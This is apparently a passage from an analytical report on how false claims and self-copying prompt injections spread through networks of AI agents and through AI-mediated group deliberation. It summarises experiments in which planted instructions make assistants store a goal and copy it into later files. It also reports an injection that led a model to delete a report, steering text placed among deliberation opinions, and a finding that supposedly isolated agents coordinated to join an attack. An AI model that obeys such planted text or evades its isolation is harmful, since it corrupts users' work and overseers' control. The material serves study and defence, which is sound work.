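The first half is the chance that the agent had already adopted the claim and kept it. The second half is the chance that it hadn't adopted the claim before but does now. If an agent reads two adopters and β is 0.3, the chance that it adopts the claim from neither is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so it adopts the claim with probability 0.51.

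While adopters are still rare, their influences are roughly additive, and each round multiplies adoption by about 1 − δ + βρ(A). Adoption therefore grows if βρ(A) > δ, meaning that agents adopt the claim faster than they drop it. Epidemic models have a threshold of the same form, which *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) credits to a 2003 paper on networks.

ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the matrix A. If every agent forwards every message it receives to all its readers, ρ(A) is the factor by which the number of copies grows per round in the long run. If five agents all read each other, each copy becomes four in the next round, so ρ(A) is 4. If four agents exchange messages only with a central agent, the central agent turns one copy into four and each of the others sends one back. The number of copies quadruples every two rounds, so ρ(A) is 2. In a one-way line of five agents, the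 copies reach the last agent and stop, so ρ(A) is 0.

To test the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted an agent as an adopter once its output contained the codeword. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each type of network, then fitted β and δ to the average curve. The values of ρ(A) below follow from the wiring they describe.

| Network of five agents | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Is βρ(A) > δ? | Final coverage |
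|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A centre and four others, linked both ways | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | Yes | 100% |
| All agents read each other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | Yes | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | No | 92.0% |
| Chain with some random return links | 0 if no return link was drawn, otherwise 1 to 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.02 | Only with a return link | 82.3% |

The fitted curves miss the observed coverage by about 3 to 7 percentage points. That is close, but many models could match four points on a curve that rises and levels off if each fit adjusted two numbers. The fit also starts every agent at the same average adoption probability, which discards the information about where the codeword entered. An agent that copies a meaningless codeword hasn't been persuaded of anything, and when Xie and colleagues fitted the model to records of simulated attacks with meaningful false claims, the typical error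 rose to about 17 points.

### How six frameworks handled a false claim

Xie and colleagues also tested six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the standing instructions of an agent at the start of the workflow. In five of the frameworks (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL), every agent adopted the notice in every run. In LangChain, the average adoption rate was 89.2%. Several of these systems included an agent that reviewed the others' work, but it didn't reliably stop the spread.

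These figures probably overstate what a false web page would do, because an agent has more reason to trust its standing instructions than a document it reads. In a separate test, the false claim arrived as an ordinary message. When stated plainly, it corrupted the final output in at most about 12% of runs in nearly every setting, except for one type of task in MetaGPT, where it did so in 47%. Claims framed as routine instructions or security warnings succeeded in 77–100% of runs in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI. The links between the agents were the same in both cases, so β depends heavily on the claim's wording.

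The position of the first adopter mattered just as much. In LangGraph, a supervisor gives tasks to worker agents and collects their results. When the researchers planted the claim in the supervisor, 100% of the agents adopted it, compared with 9.7% when they planted it in a worker. The figures for CrewAI were 100% and 15.9%. A worker's error spreads only if the supervisor accepts it. The growth condition can't account for this difference by itself, because the network, and therefore ρ(A), is the same wherever the claim enters. In the pump case, the published assessment is in the supervisor's position, and a single utility's brief is in a worker's.

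Xie and colleagues conclude that errors also take more effort to correct as work proceeds. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 "polluted rounds", one at step 4 after 2.9, and one at step 6 after 3.9. However, this measure counts the erroneous material produced before the correction, so it would rise even if every correction worked immediately. It shows how much there is to clean up but doesn't measure whether agents resist correction.

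There is better evidence that errors become harder to find. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents to extract figures from company filings, calculate changes and ratios, write a report and review it. They altered 346 figures after the first stage. A GPT-4o judge with no access to the true figures flagged 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the last agent's. By then, a wrong cost figure might have become a percentage increase and then a sentence about supply-chain trouble.

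With no checks, 60.7% of the errors survived to the final report. A single check at the end reduced this to 58.4%, while checks at every handoff reduced it to 16.2%. Part of that gap comes from the design, because no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it detected. The checks also compared figures with known correct answers, which nobody has when judging whether a pump controller is safe.

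### Networks without loops

The result for the one-way chain in the codeword test conflicts with the growth condition. Since ρ(A) is 0, βρ(A) is also 0, below the fitted δ of 0.005, so the condition predicts that the codeword won't take off, yet it reached 92% of the agents. The LangChain and MetaGPT workflows also pass work only forwards, according to the researchers, and the false notice reached 89.2% and 100% of their agents, respectively.

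The spectral radius correctly describes how a claim spreads in the long run, but in a chain of five agents the claim reaches everyone before then. *The connection between non-normality and trophic coherence in directed graphs* (2024) makes the same point about networks with few loops, where a rumour can reach most of the system and then disappear. Li, Wang and Van Mieghem (2013), in *Epidemic threshold in directed networks*, found that the spectral radius falls as more links become one-way, so a network of one-way links will look safer than it is if judged only by this number.

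A reuse graph of finished, dated documents has no loops, because a brief can cite only what was written before it. Suppose each adopter of the pump verdict caused two more, so that R was 2. The 600 direct adopters would lead to 1,200, then 2,400, then 4,800, but ρ(A) would remain 0. Loops appear when something can change after others have read it, such as a wiki page, an agent's memory or a long-running conversation.

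If agents rarely drop a claim, the condition adds little even in networks with loops. In the codeword tests, the fitted values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, and any loop in these networks makes ρ(A) at least 1. With the fitted values of β, βρ(A) is then far above δ, so the condition only shows whether there is a loop. Five rounds may be too short to observe much forgetting. *Contagion Networks* (2026) has a similar problem. Its matrix gives every agent an influence of 1 on itself, so in a fully connected network any influence between agents pushes the spectral radius above 1. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also uses the spectral radius as a stability boundary, but calculates a separate reproduction number to estimate how efficiently a claim spreads.

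A spectral radius is more informative when the matrix describes kinds of reader. Sornette, Lippiello and Petrillo (*Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes*, 2026) use a matrix in which each entry is the average number of adopters of one kind that an adopter of another kind directly causes. If the spectral radius is below 1, the cascade eventually dies out. They stress that this doesn't limit how large the cascade grows first, and they give a formula for its expected total size.

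Suppose trade newsletters also report the pump verdict. Each newsletter that adopts it causes, on average, 0.5 more newsletters and 20 utilities to adopt it. Each utility causes 0.6 more utilities to adopt it, but no newsletters. One false newsletter leads to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 newsletters in total, which cause 40 utilities to adopt the verdict, and those lead to 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100 utilities in total. The spectral radius is only 0.6, the larger of the two within-group values. It would still be 0.6 if each newsletter reached 2,000 utilities, because utilities don't cause newsletters to adopt the verdict.

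So a threat model has to count reach directly. To find the worst case, an analyst can follow every link forward from the assessment and list everything that depends on it. Multiplying by the adoption rates then gives an expected number, as in the pump calculation, as long as the analyst doesn't count an agent twice when two paths lead to it.

The links also have to occur in the right order. Russo describes three code changes, A, B and C, open in that order, each overlapping the next. If a change can pick up a fault only from one that merges while it is still open, a fault in A can reach B and then C, but a fault in C can't reach A or B. If a fault has a 50% chance of crossing each link, the expected number of faulty changes is 1.75 when it starts in A and 1 when it starts in C, although a map of the links would look the same. Likewise, a consultant who read a utility's brief in March can't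 have picked up a verdict that the utility adopted in May.

### Independent exposure and constant rates

Xie and colleagues assume that every upstream adopter makes an independent attempt to convince a reader. In the pump example, an agent that reads three briefs would adopt the verdict with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. But an agent that rejects one brief because it has seen a contradicting test report will probably reject all three, so the probability is closer to 20%. An agent that mistakes the three briefs for independent confirmations might adopt the verdict more than 49% of the time.

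The codeword tests suggest that exposures weren't independent there either. If β measured how easily an agent picks up the codeword from one message, it should be about the same in every network. But the fitted value was 0.92 in the chain, where each agent reads one other, and 0.37 in the network where each agent reads four, so a β measured in one network isn't reliable for predicting spread in another. Perhaps an agent is less likely to repeat a codeword that appears in only one of four messages.

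The model also keeps β and δ constant, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Singh and Pawar's chain shows how much the rates can vary between roles. Without checks, about 95% of the errors in the first agent's output survived the analyst, and 71% of those survived the writer, which removed many errors just by leaving figures out. The reviewer's job was to look for inconsistencies, but 92% of the remaining errors got past it.

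Multiplying average readership by the average adoption rate underestimates spread when the more widely read briefs are also adopted more often. Suppose half the pump briefs have one reader and half have five, and readers adopt the verdict from the obscure briefs 10% of the time and from the popular ones 30% of the time, perhaps because the popular ones come from better-known firms. The averages across briefs are still three readers and a 20% adoption rate, but R is now half of 1 × 0.1 plus half of 5 × 0.3, which is 0.8 instead of 0.6. The total rises from 1,500 adopters to 3,000. In experiments on spread between agents, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that a small number of widely shared files accounted for much of the spread.

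Connections were uneven among the 33,105 code changes by AI agents that Russo studied. The average change shared a file with 2.6 others open at the same time, but a change reached by following one of these links had about 108 further links, because heavily connected changes are at the end of more links. These figures measure opportunities for faults to spread, not actual faults. Russo tried to measure how often a fault crosses a link, but none of the 20 attempted replays met the conditions for a valid trial. The effect of heavily connected changes would carry over to shared analysis only if the agents that read the most are also the most widely read, which seems likely for trade publications and large consultancies.

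### When the links that carry corrections also carry errors

Cutting links between agents would limit the spread of errors, but it would also stop agents from correcting each other. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, worked out when a network can have enough links for reliable answers but few enough to keep errors from multiplying.

In one model of reliability, each agent has one piece of evidence, gets another from each of its neighbours and goes with the majority. If each piece is right 65% of the time and independent of the others, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

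For contagion, they use a reproduction number of q × τ × ρ(A). Here τ is the amount of exposure that one link carries while an agent holds the error, and q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts it. If every agent has k neighbours and the links run both ways, ρ(A) equals k, so the error dies out only if k is less than 1/(qτ). Their illustration uses 32 agents and τ = 0.12:

| q | Neighbours needed for 90% accuracy | Most neighbours before errors can multiply |
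|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 | No limit in a network this small |
| 1/3 | 16 | 24 |
| 2/3 | 16 | 12 |

In the last row, no network of this kind meets both requirements, because any network with enough links to give reliable answers also has enough for errors to multiply. Meeting both requires changing something other than the number of links, for instance by having agents check claims before they repeat them, which lowers q.

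Simulations of the same model showed that an error can still spread through a network that is below the threshold. With q = 1/3 and 16 neighbours, the reproduction number is 0.64, but the error reached at least seven of the 32 agents in 4.6% of runs. With 30 neighbours, it did so in 19.6% of runs.

The result depends on whether an agent's influence on each reader shrinks as it gains more readers. If each sender divides a fixed amount of exposure among its readers, extra links weaken the existing ones, and the reproduction number no longer depends on network density. A meeting with limited speaking time might work like that. But every reader of a published assessment gets the whole text, so the version with a fixed amount of exposure per link is the relevant one here.

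Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented yes-or-no tasks. Agents with two, four or five neighbours passed a planted error directly to an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others, respectively. In the 12 tasks followed to the end, the error reached 20% of the other agents when agents had two neighbours, and 33% when they had four or five. The researchers told each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbour's report were, and the model followed the more reliable one in every case. Two of the six sources were less reliable than the neighbour's report, so a third of exposed agents adopted the error by design. The test confirms that more links mean more exposure, but it can't show how easily grok-4.3 would pick up an error in ordinary work.

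The theory's weakest assumption is that neighbours' evidence is independent. If neighbours' errors correlate at more than about 0.06, the formula for the effective number of sources implies that no number of them can match 17 independent pieces of evidence (an agent's own and 16 others). Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.2 to 0.6 between language models. The comparison is rough because the formula applies to averages, not votes, but it suggests that extra links between similar models would bring less correction than Niu and colleagues assume, and just as much exposure to errors.

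That result also requires links that run both ways, and most links in a reuse graph run only one way. If one of the 1,000 utilities tests the controller and finds it unsafe, it can warn the three agents that read its brief. But the graph has no link that would carry this finding to the assessor or to the other 999 utilities, which all received the original error.

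## What experiments on spread between AI agents have found

An AI agent may pass on a false claim because it believes the claim and uses it in its own work, as the purchasing agents do with the pump verdict. It may also pass on text because the text includes an instruction to copy it. Most of the experiments on spread between agents involve such instructions, so their results apply only partly to a verdict that agents pass on because they believe it.

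### Assistants linked only by shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* uses the set-up closest to a chain of briefs. Each simulated person has an AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants can't message each other, and they read or write a file only when their user asks. For example, Alice's assistant might read a report and later draft a handover note, which Bob asks his own assistant to read. Something in the report can then reach Bob's assistant through the note.

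The attacker plants a message in one file, with a goal and instructions to remember the goal and include it in future files. The goals ranged from a false claim about which soft drink the user prefers to orders to run the attacker's software. To spread, the message has to get into an assistant's memory, then into a later file on an unrelated subject, and then into the memory of another assistant that reads that file. The researchers counted an assistant as an adopter once its memory contained the goal, even if the instructions were missing.

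The experiment covered 36 invented settings, such as a customer-support team or people organising social gatherings, each with 3 to 12 people and 10 to 20 time steps. Each run used one of four models for all its assistants. In the table, hop 1 means adoption directly from the planted file, hop 2 from a file that an adopter wrote, and so on.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Adoption after reading a corrupted file |
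|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% | 100% |

Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended or every agent had already adopted the goal. The researchers corrected for this with a method from medical trials that stops counting patients when they leave a study instead of treating them as dead. They estimate that 85% of chains with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 73% with GPT-OSS-120B would still have been going at hop 7. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of surviving chains halved about every two hops.

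Assistants that read a corrupted file usually adopted the goal, but they didn't often encounter one. Depending on the model, 18% to 55% of the files read by assistants that hadn't adopted the goal contained the message. Assistants that adopted the goal almost always kept it in memory for the 15 time steps the researchers tracked, but they often left it out of the files they wrote. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated it in 83–86% of their new files, and the other two models did so about half as often.

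In the pump example, all 1,000 purchasing agents read the same false assessment, so the number who adopt the error directly depends on how many believe it. The experiment's adoption rates of 69% to 100% are higher than the 60% in the example. But the researchers had refined the message for each AI model until it spread well, whereas an accidental mix-up of pump model numbers gets no such refinement.

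### A few files and assistants cause most of the spread

The researchers also ran each model in three larger settings, with 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three planted files. The message reached 60–80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% with Kimi-K2.6 and 90–100% with the other two models. The longest chain had eight hops.

Assistants that adopted the goal in the first 15 time steps each caused 1.3 to 2.1 further adoptions on average, depending on the model, so R was above 1 at first. It fell below 1 as non-adopters ran out. The highest average, for Kimi-K2.6, was largely because one assistant passed the message to 19 others. The other 24 early adopters averaged about 1.4.

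These values of R also depend on the schedule of who reads what. To keep outbreaks from dying out or trivially reaching everyone, the researchers arranged the schedule so that two to six separate files could carry the message to each assistant and most assistants were within three hops of a planted file. The results show that these models can keep a message spreading when people share files often enough, but they don't establish what R would be in a real office.

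Spread was uneven. Across the 12 large runs, 53% of adopters passed the message to nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. But widely read assistants were about as likely as others to adopt the goal. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others eventually adopted it.

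Corrupted files could also stay dangerous for a long time. Half of the transmissions happened within three time steps of an assistant writing the file, but one file was still leading to new adoptions 41 steps after it was written. That file led directly to 14 of the 30 adoptions in its run, or 22 including those further down the chain.

In another run, the first assistant to read a planted file didn't adopt the goal. But the file stayed in circulation, and three later readers adopted the goal. They and the assistants downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 adopters. An assistant that silently rejects a false file therefore protects its own user, but not the next reader. Clearing an adopter's memory has a similar limit, since the assistant may read another corrupted file the next day.

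All of this took place in synthetic workflows that a language model wrote and people checked. The researchers also prepared a separate message for each model, so a chain might break sooner in real groups, which use a mix of models. The software that ran the assistants didn't check what they saved to memory, and a product that did might give quite different results.

### Results without the attacker's service

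The main tests also gave the attacker the advantage of an outside web service. The planted instructions had assistants send each new file to this service, which inserted a fresh copy of the message and returned the file. An assistant therefore had to remember only the goal and a short instruction, and copying errors didn't build up from one hop to the next. This version of the attack wouldn't work if an organisation let its assistants contact only approved addresses.

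The researchers argue that the assistants still did the replicating, because they wrote the goal and the instructions into their drafts before contacting the service. That is a reasonable reason to call the attack self-replicating, but it doesn't show how well the message would survive without repairs.

The researchers tested this with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 settings. The planted file produced at least one adopter in 38% of runs, and the message reached a second hop in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. In total, 21% of assistants kept both the goal and the instructions, compared with 71% of assistants running the related DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the main tests. The outside service may not explain the whole gap, because the models differ and the researchers spent less effort refining this version.

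Most of the loss came from assistants leaving the message out, and less came from rewording. Assistants that had the message in memory omitted it from 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and from about 65% at the next two, although the later figures are based on very few files. When they included the message, they copied its instructions word for word 72–80% of the time.

The type of work seemed to matter too. The message reached a second hop in five of the ten runs about healthcare operations, where assistants write structured handovers, but in only one of the ten about personal productivity. These samples are too small for the exact rates to mean much. Still, a utility's purchasing brief resembles a healthcare handover more than a personal to-do list.

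### Stronger models and a simple memory screen

Some models took much more work to attack than others. The researchers searched for a message that reached a second hop in more than half of their development runs. For GPT-OSS-120B, they needed 109 runs and less than $2 of model use. For GPT-5.6 Luna, they needed 4,002 runs and about $199, not counting the cost of the AI agent that did the searching. They gave up on Grok 4.6 because of the cost after 571 runs and $59, when the message was reaching a second hop about 20% of the time.

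The researchers conclude that a more robust model raises the cost of an attack without preventing it. For Grok 4.6, this is a guess based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which had looked even more resistant after a similar number of runs but was eventually compromised. They did not test the strongest assistants available. Even so, a cost of $199 would not deter anyone with a serious reason to attack.

Checking saved memories with a small classifier worked well against these messages. When the researchers asked it whether lists of memories showed signs of prompt injection, it flagged all 104 corrupted lists and none of 104 ordinary ones. But it also flagged all 24 lists that contained legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before placing an order. When the researchers asked instead whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, the false alarms fell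 to four, and the classifier still caught every corrupted list from the main attack.

However, it flagged only one of five lists that contained a false belief and no instruction. "This pump controller is safe to connect" looks like any other fact an agent might remember. The researchers point out that blocking the instruction would still stop their attack from spreading. But the pump verdict can spread without an instruction, because the purchasing agent already writes briefs about controllers as part of its job and will repeat the verdict in them.

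### Ideas that spread by persuasion

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that agents spread by persuading each other. These ideas fall somewhere between copied instructions and believed claims, because an agent has to adopt the idea, but the idea also includes an instruction to recruit others.

In one setup, six agents shared a coding project. One of them had instructions to promote a belief and could only send messages. The researchers tried four kinds of belief: concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the global dominance of one country, and the dominance of AI over humans. At the end, they read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as an adopter only if the file clearly advocated the belief.

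Whether a belief spread depended heavily on the model the agents ran. Belief in AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The content of the belief also mattered. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 did take up the cause of whales, and in one run they started writing code to interpret whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers. Agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, the belief seldom spread to the rest of the team.

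*Share-Borne AI Virus* also found that harmful content spreads less easily. When the researchers used only goals that would damage security, the share of assistants adopting them fell from 38% to 27% with GPT-5.6 Luna, though only from 98% to 91% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This resistance probably wouldn't help much against a false safety assessment, which doesn't look harmful.

The other set-up in *Mind Viruses* tested longer chains. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Agents whose files made them likely to pass something on then met new agents, for up to ten hops. Many ideas changed because each agent reworded them or blended them with its existing instructions. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into a note about depending on Linux infrastructure. Such ideas could keep spreading just as well after losing their original content.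 The ideas that kept their content over many hops tended to include a request to copy part of the text exactly.

If believed claims change in the same way, the pump verdict might reach later readers as a different false statement. A utility that searched its files for the assessment's original wording would then miss the changed version.

In these experiments, adding a brief warning about self-propagating ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune to them. The one-sentence warning in Becker and colleagues' debates helped much less. The tests differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the gap is that an idea with an instruction to recruit others is easy to recognise once someone has described the pattern, whereas a false statement about a pump controller looks much like a true one.

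Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly describes the risk as easy to mitigate for now. It adds that agents could influence each other through subliminal associations, without any visible argument, and that this would be much harder to filter or monitor.

### Facts lost in rewriting

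Facts can also be lost without an attack. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite ten short news articles 30 times, with each version based on the one before. The model played one of 21 characters, such as a young parent, a religious leader or an investigative journalist. After each rewrite, an AI auditor checked whether the text still answered ten factual questions about the original.

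The researchers averaged the number of lost answers over the 30 versions. When the same character did every rewrite, the average was above three in 66 of the 210 combinations of character and article, between one and three in 97, and at most one in 47. The young parent lost the most, about 5.5 on average, while journalists and technical or medical experts lost fewer than two. Losses also varied by article, from an average of less than one for a story about education to 4.2 for a crime story. The researchers report that distortion grew rapidly when they assigned characters at random along the chain.

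Maurya and colleagues call an average loss above three "propaganda" and one between one and three a "lie". These names are misleading, because the auditor checks only whether the correct answer is still there. A version that leaves out a date gets the same score as one that gives the wrong date. The experiment is therefore better evidence of lost information than of new false claims. It also used GPT-4o, which is an old model by now.

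Omissions can still make a summary false, because a lost fact may be a condition that the verdict depends on, as with the untested remote maintenance feature. A purchasing agent writes more like an expert than like a young parent, but even the most faithful characters lost more than one fact in ten on average.

Singh and Pawar's altered company figures remain the more direct evidence that false claims can spread because agents believe them, since no text contained an instruction to copy the figures.

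### Self-replicating injections and evidence from the field

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). It found them in June while training GPT-5.6 to withstand GPT-Red, its automated attacker. OpenAI trains GPT-Red against a group of other models, rewarding GPT-Red when it makes one of them fail and the other models when they resist and finish their work.

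CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes three attacks. In the simplest, a user asked an assistant to answer an email, and hidden text led it to include the whole email in its reply, so the next reader received the hidden text too. In another, a fake system warning in a dataset led the model to delete a report and copy the attack into a file. The third led the model through a series of Slack messages until it forwarded the injection to other people. The first two attacks worked on a model based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the third worked on GPT-5.5.

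In the set-up OpenAI describes, the attacker had the explicit goal of making the model repeat the injection where others could read it. The examples therefore show that an automated attacker can find such text when it looks for it. They don't show how often the attacks succeed or whether such text would arise by chance. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI has seen no sign of these injections in a real incident or anywhere outside its training environments. OpenAI has made self-copying one of GPT-Red's goals in training future models, and it expects those models to resist such attacks better.

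Real agents have influenced each other on a large scale in testing. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

There is very little evidence from deployed systems. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents interacting at its peak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a January 2026 report by Riegler and Gautam that 506 posts with prompt injections aimed at AI readers appeared there within 72 hours. These posts show that people or agents were publicly trying to influence other agents, but a count of posts can't show how many agents obeyed an injection or whether any passed it on.

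## Corrupting group deliberation that AI summarises or mediates

In AI-mediated deliberation, an AI system summarises, drafts, selects or combines what the members of a group contribute. The group is supposed to reach its own conclusion, unlike the readers in the pump example, who take in somebody else's. For another invented example, suppose a regional water authority asks residents whether it should connect its pumps to a network so that operators can control them remotely. Residents send comments, a model summarises them and drafts a statement, and the residents vote on it.

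### What a fact-check can't establish

If the authority tells residents that the controller is safe, an engineer can test the controller, but no similar test exists for the claim that "residents support the plan if bills don't rise". The fairness of that claim depends on who had a chance to comment, what happened to the objections and whether people knew what they were voting for. The asset therefore includes fair representation, meaning the result reflects participants' views in reasonable proportion, and legitimacy, meaning people who disagree with the result still have good reason to accept it.

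A group can deliberate fairly and still agree on something false. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, and notes that it only looks for common ground among people who are already informed and doesn't inform them itself. If every resident had read the false pump verdict, the machine could write a statement that accurately represents them all but rests on an error. Conversely, an organiser could unfairly discard every comment from one neighbourhood and still publish a report in which each sentence is true.

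### From the question to the report

| Step | What can go wrong | Who could cause it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | The question assumes that the controller is safe | The authority, perhaps because it relied on a false assessment | A participant who knows the subject |
| Admitting participants | One person registers many times, or some residents never hear of the consultation | An outsider with many accounts, or the organiser | Whoever checks registrations, or the residents left out |
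| Collecting statements | Comments contain false claims or instructions aimed at the model | Any participant | Anyone who reads the original comments |
| Grouping and summarising | The summary drops a minority's objection | The model by accident, or the firm that operates it | The people who objected, if they see the summary |
| Drafting a common position | The draft favours one side, or is too vague to commit anyone | The model, its operator or a participant who planted text | Participants, if they can criticise the draft |
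| Voting | Fake participants vote | An outsider, or an insider who can add accounts | Whoever holds the voting records |
| Reporting the result | The report omits a condition or overstates agreement | The authority, or an agent that summarises the report | Participants, if the authority publishes the statement and the counts |

The wording of the question can limit the options people consider before anyone comments. For example, "How should the authority connect its pumps?" leaves out the option of not connecting them. An operator can do something similar, but less visibly, through the model's standing instructions. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) points out that a prompt can determine which stakeholders an answer represents, what counts as harm and what a "balanced" answer must include.

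Participants cannot easily notice errors in the summary. A resident can check whether it mentions her own point, but she would have to read all the other comments to know whether it weights each point fairly.

People who are absent from a deliberation can't check what the AI produces. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that simulates absent stakeholders during a discussion. In a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability, participants said it raised perspectives they hadn't considered, though some of its contributions were too general. The stakeholders it simulated had no chance to correct it.

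### Thirteen fake supporters, or none

Suppose the authority adopts a statement only if at least 60% of voters support it in each of two groups. One group mainly worries about bills and the other about security, and each has 50 members. The statement "The authority should connect its pumps to a network" has 35 supporters in the bills group (70%) but only 25 in the security group (50%), so it fails. If an attacker adds x fake supporters to the security group, the statement passes when

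(25 + x) / (50 + x) ≥ 0.6

This gives x ≥ 12.5, so 13 fake supporters are enough, raising support to 38 of 63, or 60.3%. The two-group rule makes the attack harder, because software that groups people by their answers will put the fake participants in the wrong group unless they first answer like people who worry about security. Blocking a statement takes fewer fake participants. If the security group had 35 genuine supporters, nine fake opponents would reduce support to 35 of 59, or 59.3%.

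A biased summariser can misrepresent what groups support without any fake participants. Suppose it drafts the statement "The authority should modernise its pumps" and leaves out the network. The statement passes with the support of 32 of the 50 members of the security group (64%) and most of the bills group. The authority then reports that both groups back its plan, which includes the network. An identity check would not detect the problem, because the votes are genuine.

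### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, Tessler and colleagues described the Habermas Machine, the best-known system for drafting common positions. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how free discussion can justify decisions. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), one of the system's two language models writes candidate statements and the other predicts how far participants would endorse each one.

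*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes the UK experiment from 2023. In about 20 minutes, groups of about five people wrote their opinions on issues such as the minimum wage, chose among AI-drafted statements, criticised them, and selected a final version. About 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and participants rated the AI's as better at reflecting minority views.

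That margin is modest, and people may prefer a statement because it is vague enough for everyone to accept. Attackers may also want to control the model that predicts endorsement, because whoever controls it controls which drafts the group sees. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports two deeper criticisms. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the optimisation target, the training data and the method of combining opinions each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

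An AI mediator doesn't have to produce agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that its output could also be "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". That would make it harder to hide an objection behind vague wording.

Later projects have used AI mediation on harder subjects and given it more of the work. Gudiño-Rosero cites Israeli-Palestinian peace dialogues in which language models cut the time needed from months to hours, and statements such as a call for an immediate ceasefire received 84–96% agreement. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for people, so that participants don't have to keep reading, writing and coming back.

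An AI representative can misreport the views of the person it represents even when nobody attacks it. In a test with Brazilian voters, Gudiño-Rosero found that fine-tuned models predicted which of two policies a person would choose about 70–77% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were more accurate for people who described themselves as younger, liberal or college-educated, so a deliberation among such representatives would distort some people's views more than others'. The models in that test are now old, and better ones may narrow the gap.

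### Text planted among the opinions

Gudiño-Rosero also used data from the Habermas Machine experiment to test prompt injection. The test covered 62 policy questions and seven fairly small models, none of which was used in the original experiment. In each trial, text written to steer the model replaced one of a group's three to six opinions. A classifier then labelled the model's drafted statement as supporting the proposal, opposing it or ambiguous. The analysis included only cases where the statement had matched the majority before the attack.

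When the planted text argued for the proposal, 58% of the statements that had opposed it switched to support, as did 79.2% of the ambiguous ones. When it argued against the proposal, 35.3% of the supportive statements and 49.2% of the ambiguous ones switched to opposition. The most contested questions were therefore the easiest to manipulate. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. Gudiño-Rosero infers that the planted text worked more because the models couldn't separate participants' text from instructions than because it was persuasive.

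Gudiño-Rosero tested a defence on Llama 3.1 8B. A detector flagged 99.3% of the planted texts and no genuine opinions, and the software replaced each flagged text with a note that an opinion had been deleted. Yet the share of statements that changed position fell only from 57.9% to 47.7%, so much of the instability probably has another cause. Gudiño-Rosero reports that untrained models are bad at working out what the majority thinks, so a statement might have changed after almost any edit to the opinions. To measure the attack's own effect, one would also have to swap one ordinary opinion for another and see how often the statement changes.

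Converting each opinion into a position and a few bullet points reduced the figure to 41.6%. Training the model to count the positions before writing reduced it to 20.2%. But this full defence also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack, and it enforces a majority rule, which isn't what everyone wants from a statement of common ground.

The test also left out the later stages of the Habermas Machine, in which participants criticise the drafts and choose among them. People who had argued against a proposal would probably notice a statement endorsing it in a group of five, but they might not in a consultation with thousands of comments, although one planted comment would also be a far smaller part of what the model reads. Gudiño-Rosero didn't test groups of that size, or participants who exaggerate their views to shift a compromise in their favour, a tactic that a filter looking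 for instructions wouldn't catch.

### Minorities missing from summaries

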